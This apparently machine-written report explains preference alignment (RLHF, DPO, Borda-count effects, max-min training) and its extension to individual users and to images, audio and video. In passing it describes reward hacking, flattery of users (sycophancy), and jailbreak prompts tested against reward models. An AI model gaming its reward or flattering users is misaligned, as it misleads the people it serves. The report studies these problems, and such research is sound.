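# Aligning AI models to individual users and to images, audio and video

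## How models are aligned to average preferences, and what the two extensions change

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. The trained model can continue a web page fluently, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions well or refuse dangerous requests. Preference alignment is the next stage of training. People compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer, and developers adjust the model until its outputs match those picks.

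Alignment training usually pools many people's preferences, uses only text, and gives every user the same model. Two lines of research change this. Personal alignment fits a model's behaviour to the preferences of one identified user. Multimodal alignment applies preference and safety training to models that take in or produce images, audio and video. *On the Essence and Prospect* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a survey of alignment methods, paired the two as new frontiers of the field. They have little in common technically, but both start from the same few equations.

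### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that scores any output, to those rankings. Finally, they trained the policy (the model that writes the answers) to earn high scores. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

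Fitting a reward model takes some assumption about how scores turn into choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an output and $r(x, y)$ for its score. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

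where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Developers tune the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

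with $y_w$ the output the person chose and $y_l$ the one they passed over.

The policy $\pi$ then has to raise its reward without wandering too far from its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on outputs that resemble its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd outputs that score well but nobody wants, a failure known as reward hacking.

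RLHF is expensive and often unstable, since it keeps several large networks in play at once and samples fresh outputs all through training. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They began from a known fact: the problem above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

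$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO training step makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as existing methods.

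### What happens to disagreement

These formulas have no term for the person who made the choice. This omission matters because people disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, while random choices would agree on 50%. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues sent most comparisons to a single contractor, so the data offered little basis for distinguishing mistakes from differences in taste.

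*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a simple case in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, and argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. The equations support this argument, and the result they give is more lopsided than an average. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to a 60/40 split gives direct answers a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the exact solution above, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model equally inclined to both styles, the odds of a direct answer are then $1.5^{10}$, or roughly 58 to 1. Careful caveats, which 40% of annotators prefer, would appear in fewer than 2% of outputs. The policy would reproduce the 60/40 split only at $\beta = 1$. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the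 target of current alignment practice as the mean of everyone's personal preference distributions, but at a low drift penalty the optimisation produces something closer to a majority vote.

But people also want many of the same things. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the group left out, so the pooled reward evidently reflected much more than the quirks of the people who supplied it. This result may not extend to other populations, since all the contractors came through the same two vendors, most spoke English, and they lived mainly in the United States and Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to a specific group of people, and suggested that later models might take the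 preferences of a chosen group as an input.

### Adding the user to the reward

Personal alignment takes that suggestion down to the individual. In the notation of Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, the reward $r(x, y)$ becomes $r(x, y, u)$, the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$ in the eyes of user $u$, and the aim is one best policy per user:

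$$\pi_u^* = \arg\max_{\pi_u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_u(\cdot \mid x, u)}\; r(x, y, u) \qquad \text{for every user } u$$

With the drift penalty added back, this is the RLHF problem solved separately for each person. Developers can do this without storing a separate model for everyone. They can keep one shared model and add a small set of parameters for each user, or they can give the model a user representation, which is text, numbers or past examples that represent what the person likes.

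The algebra is simple, but collecting enough data from each user is hard. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts average roughly 800 per contractor, and the contractors were paid to rank answers. An ordinary user might rate a handful of answers, or none. Xie and colleagues point to the usual remedy, borrowed from recommender systems, which is to group users who seem alike and use the group's data to fill in for each member's missing ratings. This brings back some of the averaging, though over fewer people.

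One reason not to let $u$ determine the whole reward is that rewarding one person's approval can also encourage flattery (sycophancy). Guan and colleagues therefore put universal values such as honesty and harmlessness first, and optimise personal preferences only within the limits those values set. Where those limits should lie is debatable, and their formula does not specify it.

Pluralistic alignment sounds like the same project and mostly isn't. The term covers any attempt to make a model serve or represent many differing views, whether or not it adapts to anyone in particular. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three versions:

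- An Overton-pluralistic model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers to a question.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully takes on a given value, perspective or group when someone asks for it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the three kinds of pluralistic alignment with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The Overton answer presents the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions, and for making no change. A steerable model told to prioritize people with limited mobility reasons from that priority. A distributional model, asked many times, gives the three answers in a 50/30/20 split if the population is split that way.

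Personal alignment aims to give one particular person the answer they would want to hear. Sorensen and colleagues treat such customisation as an application of steerable pluralism, which seems right mechanically, since both condition the model on some extra input. Wu and Bodhwani keep the two apart because success at one does not imply success at the other. In their example, two groups of equal size favour an option at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model assigns each group the other's rate. The model's overall rate of 50% is correct, but it is wrong about both groups. Conversely, an assistant that fits each of its users exactly may never show any of them that the others disagree. It is therefore safer to treat matching an opinion poll and pleasing individual users as separate results, each needing its own evidence.

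### Putting images, audio and video into the prompt or the output

The multimodal extension keeps the pooled reward but changes what $x$ and $y$ may contain. When a person asks a question about a photograph, the photograph becomes part of the prompt. In *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the reward as $r(I, x, y)$ and the policy as $\pi(y \mid I, x)$, where $I$ is the image. The RLHF and DPO formulas are otherwise unchanged. When a person asks for a picture, a song or a film clip, $x$ may be plain text and $y$ is the generated media.

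The commonest design for the first case is the vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. It has three parts. An encoder, trained beforehand on images, turns the picture into a list of vectors, typically one for each small patch. A projection, often just a layer or two, converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted patches along with the question and writes its answer. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, write the scheme for any set of inputs $m_1, \dots, m_n$ as

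$$\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{late}} = \mathcal{G}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(\{P_i(E_i(m_i))\}_{i=1}^{n}\big)\Big)$$

with $E_i$ the encoder and $P_i$ the projection for each kind of input, and $\mathcal{G}$ an output stage. They call it late fusion, since the kinds of data meet only at the end of the line. Two early systems show how little had to be new. LLaVA joined an existing image encoder to an existing language model and trained the pair on image conversations that GPT-4 had written, and the makers of MiniGPT-4 trained nothing but a single projection layer.

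Newer models combine the data earlier. In what An and colleagues call mid-fusion, features from the encoders enter the inner layers of a shared network. Early fusion drops the separate encoders and turns text, image patches and sound into tokens for one network. Some early-fusion models can produce pictures or speech as well as take them as input. The choice matters for alignment because a late-fusion model contains a language model that may already have had its preference training, all of it on text. Only tests can show whether the good behavior it learned from text carries over to requests that arrive as pictures.

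Many image, video and sound generators are diffusion models. To train one on images, developers add random noise of varying strength to real images and teach a network to estimate the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many small steps. The equations above are hard to apply to these models. The DPO loss uses the exact probability of a text, which a language model computes one token at a time. The probability of a finished image is much harder to compute with a diffusion model, so preference training has to approximate it or work from the reward in some other way.

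### Two meanings of "multimodal alignment"

"Alignment" has two meanings in multimodal work. As Wang and colleagues noted, it conventionally meant matching representations across kinds of data, so that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" end up close together inside the model. It later came to mean making the model do what people want. Yu and colleagues place the two at different stages of training. Pre-training on pairs of images and captions matches the representations, then instruction tuning teaches the model to hold a conversation, and preference alignment comes last. This report is about preference alignment.

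A model can identify every pill in a photograph and still give reckless advice about taking them. Poor perception also makes answers worse, since a model that misreads the picture will hallucinate, describing objects that are not there. Much of the early preference training for vision-language models aimed to reduce such hallucinations. Adding the image $I$ to the DPO loss does not force the policy to use the image, because the loss falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more probable, for whatever reason. Yu and colleagues describe several methods that add a term to the loss to discourage the policy from ignoring the image.

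### The two frontiers in 2024

When Wang and colleagues surveyed the field in March 2024, both extensions were new. They judged that multimodal alignment was at a very early stage. It concentrated on getting models to follow instructions and overlooked wider human values such as virtues and social norms, and harmlessness remained a serious unsolved problem. They had little work to review beyond instruction-tuned systems such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and a couple of projects that had tuned image generators on human choices.

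*On the Essence and Prospect* mixed two aims in its section on personal alignment, making a model imitate a personality and making it a better assistant for a particular person. Only the second is personal alignment in the sense used here. The section described two practical obstacles to it, efficiency and data. Long personal prompts slow a model down, and tuning a model for each individual is expensive. Preferences change and are hard to define, and collecting enough of them intrudes on privacy. The section also listed bias, echo chambers and over-dependence as risks. The topic's standing was uncertain enough that the conference version (2024) dropped the section and named "alignment goal" as the second frontier instead.

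Multimodal alignment has since advanced faster than alignment to individual users. In March 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that most multimodal models skipped the preference stage. By May 2026, An and colleagues were treating preference data and reinforcement learning as ordinary parts of building a multimodal model. But in November 2026, Poole and Jahanbakhsh reported in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* that the dominant methods still learn a single policy for all users.

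## Theory: what a single reward loses and when individual ones can be learned

With only two answers to choose between, pooled training comes close to a majority vote. Most prompts have more than two possible answers, and then the pooled reward can rank first an answer that most people like less than one of the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward fitted to pooled choices ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place on every ballot. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but never reaches the reward model, such as the identity of the person choosing, a lapse of attention or the instructions an annotator was following.

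### How pooled choices become a ranking

Suppose 100 users compare three answers. Sixty of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of users who prefer the row's answer to the column's. The sum of each row is that answer's Borda score.

| | over A | over B | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
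| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60 of the 100 users prefer A to B, because the other 40 rank A last and nobody ranks B last. A personal model would give A to the 60 and B to the 40, so everyone would get their first choice.

The proof rests on what happens when the Bradley-Terry loss reaches its minimum. At that point every output $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

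where $p(a,c)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. The right-hand side is the Borda score. The left-hand side is the total of wins that the fitted model predicts for $a$, and it rises with the reward $r(a)$. An output with a higher Borda score therefore has to get a higher reward.

Solving these equations for the example puts B's reward about 0.31 above A's, and A's about 1.24 above C's. The fitted model predicts that 58% of users would choose B over A, but 40% actually do. No single set of scores can reproduce these users' choices, so the fit matches only the totals. If the drift penalty is $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model gives all three answers equally often, the trained policy gives B about 95% of the time.

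The theorem assumes unlimited data, a finite list of outputs, pairs drawn uniformly from that list, and a reward free to take any value for each output. Real training data is much less complete and less even, and the choice of pairs can change which output earns the higher reward. If nobody in the example had compared anything with C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40 and earned the higher reward. A developer can therefore change which answer users get just by changing which answers the annotators see.

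Annotators can also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. Voting theorists have long known that people can gain this way under Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF has the same problem. If 21 of the 60 users who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 1.19 and A would win. They would need to know roughly how everyone else was choosing. Paid contractors seldom do, but an organised group of users might.

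### Strength of preference

Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. The leading example in *Distributional Preference Learning* is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of students lose one unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain ten, the average student gains 1.2 units. But students choose against the information four to one, so the reward model learns to give lower rewards to responses that include it.

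The general version of this is an identity for the Borda score of an output $a$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a, z))\big]$$

Here $z$ is the hidden context (such as a particular person), $u(a,z)$ is that person's utility for output $a$, and $F_z$ converts a utility into the share of outputs the person likes no better. Each person contributes a percentile, so their top-ranked output counts the same whether it would change their life or they only slightly prefer it to the others.

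This does no harm if people's departures from the average look like the same random noise for every output, because the Borda order then matches the order of average utility. Without that condition the two orders can disagree, even when the majority favours the output with the higher average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from any number of comparisons, because different sets of utilities can lead to identical choices. They do not think average utility is always the right answer, since it would give extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

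### Detecting disagreement without knowing who disagrees

Distributional preference learning, the method that gives the paper its title, replaces each output's single score with a spread of possible scores. In one version the spread is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a chosen output $w$ and a rejected output $l$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\sqrt{s_w^2 + s_l^2}}\right)$$

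with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If people make conflicting choices about an output, the model can fit them better by widening its spread. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Either way, developers can compute $r^2$, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs. The remainder comes from hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The model was trained without labels showing which question an annotator had answered. With the normal-distribution version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 on the two together, so the method detected the hidden difference.

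They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The second distributional version did so for 32.1% when judged by its average score, but for 13.4% when judged by the bottom 1% of its spread. The improvement evidently came from this more cautious scoring, which the spread made possible. With the cautious scoring, the model picked the more helpful answer to harmless questions 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The experiment did not go on to train a chatbot with these reward models.

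For personal alignment, the method serves as a diagnostic, because a wide spread in an output's scores indicates that people disagree about it. But the model treats the scores of two outputs as independent, so it doesn't capture whether the people who like output A also like output B. Learning an individual's preferences requires knowing who made each choice.

### What a distinctive group loses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, kept the pooled reward and asked how badly it must fit a particular group. They assume that rewards are linear, so that an output's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Let $w$ be the weights that reproduce everyone's pooled choices, $w_u$ the weights that reproduce group $u$'s choices, $\eta_u$ the group's share of the feedback, and $D$ the largest possible size of an output's feature vector. Then

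$$\|w - w_u\| \;\geq\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}$$

The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how far group $u$ stands out. It is the distance between group $u$'s choices and those of some reference group, minus the largest such distance for any other group. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choices. If those two groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, the minimum mismatch is four times as large for the smaller group as for the larger one.

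Their impossibility theorem extends this from rewards to behaviour. A policy trained on the pooled reward must fall short of the policy that would suit group $u$ best, and the minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes more distinctive or supplies less of the feedback. However, the printed bound contains $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ where the proof requires its square, and the derivation drops the normalising constant $Z(x)$ when it converts policies back into rewards. The result also assumes that one reward can reproduce the pooled choices exactly, which is impossible for the users of A, B and C above. It is therefore safest to use the theorem as evidence that a shortfall exists and as a rough guide to what makes it larger, but not to calculate its size.

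"Impossibility" is also a strong word for this. If two groups want different things, no single policy can be the best one for both, however developers train it. Chakraborty and colleagues accept this and ask who should bear the loss. Following the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, they train the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\, r_u(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

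Their method first finds the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, refits each model to its own users, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Then, at every step of policy training, it identifies the group currently doing worst and updates the policy in that group's favour.

In the three-answer example, suppose a first choice is worth 2 points to a user, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. Ignoring the drift penalty, the max-min policy would give A a third of the time and B two thirds, and both groups would average 1.33 points. The split would be the same if the first group had 99 members and the second had one. That protects small groups, but it also lets one unusual person greatly change the answers everyone else gets. Another difficulty is that choices determine a group's rewards only up to an added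 constant, so which group counts as worst off depends partly on where developers set each group's zero.

The experiments suggest that pooling preferences does substantial harm and that correcting it sacrifices little. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators, one preferring answers that an elementary-school pupil could understand and the other answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. With equal numbers of each, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, below chance. Policies trained on that imbalanced reward beat the untuned model, by GPT-4's judgement, in 55% of comparisons under the majority's standard and 45% under the minority's. The max-min policy beat it in 57.5% and 60%, respectively.

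Those annotators were about as easy to tell apart as possible, because each followed one of two opposite instructions. The method had sorted all of them correctly by its fourth round. Human users who differ by degrees and in many ways at once would be harder to sort.

### Why Arrow's theorem is only an analogy

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into one group ranking can meet three conditions at once. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two. Borda count fails the last condition, as the effect of removing C showed.

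Arrow's theorem applies to the idealised case in which everyone has a fixed ranking and the reward model merges them all, but it carries over poorly to alignment as a whole. Real choices are noisy, and how often a person picks one answer over another gives some information about strength of preference, which Arrow's rankings leave out. A policy can also mix its answers, so it need not commit to a ranking. The shortfall in *MaxMin-RLHF* arises instead because two groups have different best policies, which would be a problem even with only two options and no voting paradox.

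Arrow's theorem concerns a group that must share one ranking, such as a town choosing a mayor. An assistant, however, can give its users different answers to the same question. Personal alignment therefore doesn't have to merge preferences, except when setting any limits that apply to everybody, but it does have to learn each person's reward from very little data.

### When individual rewards can be learned

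Learning every user's reward from scratch would waste what users have in common. Many of the methods that researchers have tried therefore learn one set of features for everybody and a short list of weights for each person. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analysed this design, partly to explain why experiments disagree about whether personalisation helps. The reward is

$$r(x, y, u) = \lambda_u^{\top} \phi(x, y)$$

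where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features of the output, shared by all users, and $\lambda_u$ is the list of weights that user $u$ puts on them. The learner has to discover both. In each round a user arrives with a prompt, the current policy produces a few outputs, the user picks one, and the learner refits everything to all the choices so far. It never tries an output merely to find out what someone thinks of it.

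Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the output that the learner ranks first is not the user's real favourite. The central condition is that users' weights vary enough for their choices to reveal any error the learner could make about the shared features that would change some user's best output.

In symbols, let $G = \mathbb{E}_u[\lambda_u \lambda_u^{\top}]$ summarise the users' weights, and let $g = \phi' - \phi$ be the difference between a mistaken set of features and the true one, each measured relative to its average over the starting model's outputs. Then $g^{\top} G\, g$ equals $\mathbb{E}_u[(\lambda_u^{\top} g)^2]$, the average squared error in users' rewards. The condition is

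$$\liminf_{\delta \to 0}\; \inf_{Q(\delta)}\; \mathbb{E}\big[g^{\top} G\, g\big] > 0$$

where $Q(\delta)$ contains every pairing of a possible truth with a mistaken rival whose user weights are within $\delta$ of the true ones and whose recommendations would still cost users at least some fixed amount. A simple way to guarantee the condition is for $G$ to have full rank, which means that the users' weights between them cover every direction in the feature space.

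An example with two features, brevity and warmth, shows this. A curt reply has features (2, 0) and a kind one has features (1, 2). Ana cares only about brevity, with weights (1, 0), and prefers the curt reply. Ben cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1), and prefers the kind one. If the learner has the weights right but wrongly gives the kind reply a warmth of −1, it will predict that Ben chooses that reply 27% of the time. He will actually choose it 88% of the time, so the learner can soon detect the mistake from his choices. If the two users and the two replies come up equally often, both diagonal entries of $G$ are ½, and $\mathbb{E}[g^{\top} G\, g]$ is 1.125.

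If Carl, whose weights are (2, 0), replaces Ben, both users care only about brevity, the warmth entry of $G$ is 0, and $\mathbb{E}[g^{\top} G\, g]$ is 0. The learner's mistake about warmth doesn't affect any choice Ana or Carl makes, so even a million rounds would not correct it. If Ben then signs up, the system will offer him the curt reply until he supplies the missing information about warmth himself.

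### Bounded and logarithmic regret

Kang's main theorem is that, under the diversity condition, total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long the system runs. If diversity fails, every learner in a broad class has worst-case regret of at least a constant times $\log T$ after $T$ rounds, so this minimum rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in use. A related result shows that, when learning from stored choices, the number of choices needed to bring expected regret below $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

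Kang presents diversity as both necessary and sufficient for bounded regret, but the logarithmic case can never arise under the theorem's own assumptions. The example with Carl suggests why. The learner's ignorance of warmth adds no regret for Ana and Carl, because a feature that no current user cares about cannot change a current user's best answer. An error that does change someone's best answer must also change that person's rewards, and so their choices. Kang's proof for stored data shows that this is true in all cases, using only the other assumptions, and an earlier theorem in the same paper shows that it is equivalent to diversity. Diversity therefore always holds for the fixed set of users that the theorems cover. The condition matters for people who join later, like Ben, but the theorems don't cover them.

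The ceiling can also be very high. For choices between two outputs, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a policy that weights outputs by the exponential of their estimated reward, Kang's formula gives a ceiling of more than four million times the largest loss possible in a single round. Learning was faster than this worst case in Kang's simulation, which had ten artificial users, ten features and 100 candidate outputs for each prompt. Regret levelled off early in all three runs, but the last mistakes came after roughly 103,000, 225,000 and 380,000 rounds, or at least 10,000 choices per user. By comparison, InstructGPT's paid contractors ranked outputs for about 800 prompts each. The simulated users were diverse throughout, so the simulation did not test learning without diverse users.

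### Linear weights, clear winners and stable tastes

The linearity assumption rules out very little, because a feature can depend on the prompt. If someone enjoys jokes in small talk but hates them in medical advice, "joke in a medical answer" can be its own feature. At the extreme, the learner could use one feature per user, equal to that user's whole reward. The weights would then be perfectly diverse and $G$ would have full rank, but no user's choices would help predict anyone else's. The saving in data comes from having few features compared with the number of users. The theorem doesn't show that a few features can capture what people want, which has to be tested empirically.

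Assuming a clear best answer is a much stronger requirement. Kang requires every user to have a single favourite for practically every prompt, ahead of the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, and this must hold for every combination of features and weights that the learner allows. A user with weights (2, 1) scores the curt reply and the kind reply at 4 each, so the assumption excludes that user and everyone close to them. If the learner allowed weights to vary smoothly from Ana's to Ben's, they would pass through such a tie, so the method needs prior knowledge that no users are near it.

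Kang argues that treating tiny differences in quality as ties is a natural convention, because annotators often disagree about close comparisons anyway. This is partly reasonable, since confusing two nearly equal answers makes very little difference to a user. But long answers to open questions have a great many near-duplicates, and the proof of a fixed ceiling holds only if there are no small losses to add up.

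The model also gives each user one fixed set of weights. If tastes change, old choices become misleading evidence, and every change can bring a new round of mistakes, so total regret need not stay bounded. If tastes instead vary with circumstances, the Borda problem recurs within a single person. Siththaranjan and colleagues count the day of the week as hidden context when it affects choices and is missing from the model's input. Suppose a user ranks three kinds of answer A, B, C on 60 working days and B, C, A on 40 days off. A personal reward model trained without the date as input will learn to score B highest, although B is the user's second choice on most days.

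## Arguments over how far a model should follow one person

Even a system that could predict every choice a user makes would have to decide which of that person's wishes to follow when they conflict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

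### Present wishes, considered wishes and interests

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguished six things an AI system might be aligned with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do according to the individual or society. These differ for Alice. If she orders burgers most evenings, her revealed preference is for burgers. Her informed preference depends on how well she understands the risks, and her interest in staying healthy is a reason not to order them.

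Preference training learns from people's choices, so it comes closest to following revealed preferences, which Gabriel objects to on several grounds. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. People who have had very little may learn to want very little, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, so a model that serves their existing wants can help keep them deprived. Everyday choices are also poor evidence of what someone would want in an emergency.

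Informed preferences exclude mistakes that come from missing facts or bad reasoning. But nobody can observe them, so a developer or a model has to judge what a better-informed Alice would want. A person who knows all the facts may also still want something self-destructive. Appealing to the person's interests instead guards against this, and people broadly agree on the main things that make a life good. Autonomy is one of them, though, so an assistant that looks after Alice's interests still has to weigh her health against her freedom to eat what she likes.

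Gabriel favours principles, which can leave room for the user to direct the model within fixed constraints. For example, John Stuart Mill's rule lets people do as they wish unless they harm others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It defines values more narrowly, as the criteria a person uses in choosing that are not merely means to something else. Developers can at least ask users about these criteria.

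Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that an individual's preferences should be the target. They accept a learned reward for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort. But a general assistant that serves someone for years will also face changing preferences and choices the person has no settled way to rank. They would align it with the ideal of a good assistant, one that learns what the user wants but takes its standards of conduct from its role. It would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, sometimes put the user's deeper values ahead of an immediate request, and refuse to harm other people.

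They argue in part that RLHF annotators mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it follows the instructions, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves. In personal alignment, the person who asks the question also rates the answer, so the ratings record what that person likes, and Gabriel's objections apply more strongly to these ratings than to pooled data.

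A good human assistant might place Alice's order or might first remind her of her request, so the ideal of a good assistant does not settle her case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide what the ideal requires. The ideal does, however, separate learning what the user wants from deciding how to act on it. A single personal reward $r(x, y, u)$ combines these two tasks. Researchers are often unclear about what they are aligning models to. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) sorted 281 language-technology papers by the behaviour the researchers were trying to produce, and "underspecified" was the most common label.

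### The case for personal alignment and the objections to it

Gârbacea argues for following the individual because personalisation serves people with unusual preferences much better without serving anyone else worse. The three-answer example in the previous section is such a case. She adds that personalisation lets people set their own norms instead of inheriting the annotators', and saves them from having to rewrite prompts to get the behaviour they want.

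The claim that nobody loses holds if the system has accurate rewards for each user. A system with only five ratings from a user may predict that user's preferences wrongly and serve them worse than a generic model would. The claim also covers only users, and personalisation may also harm other people. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists political polarisation among the possible harms.

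Gârbacea answers several objections, some more convincingly than others. One is that hundreds of millions of people already use pooled models happily, so the gains from personalisation may be too small to justify the cost and risk. She replies that these users have never tried a personalised model, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Both points are correct, but neither shows that users would prefer a personalised model or how much they would gain from it. She also cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether users prefer the results.

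Her reply about cost is strong on computing but weaker on data. The small sets of parameters that adapt a shared model to each user add little to its running costs, and S-LoRA can serve thousands of them at once from a single graphics processor. For data, she points to methods that need only a few examples and to existing opinion surveys. But surveys record what groups think about public questions, which is little help in predicting how one user wants a contract explained. A few examples are enough only if people differ in a few main ways, an assumption that Kang's theorem also leaves untested. Kirk and colleagues also count the user's effort as a burden, because giving feedback is unpaid work that benefits the provider.

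Critics also worry that if everyone has a different model, society loses the shared standards it needs to audit AI systems and hold their makers responsible. Gârbacea calls this a false dichotomy, because tone and emphasis can vary while rules on accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. Common rules are therefore still possible, but personalization makes them harder to enforce. A model might follow a rule with a new user and break it with someone whose profile has built up over a year, so auditors would have to test many profiles as well as many prompts.

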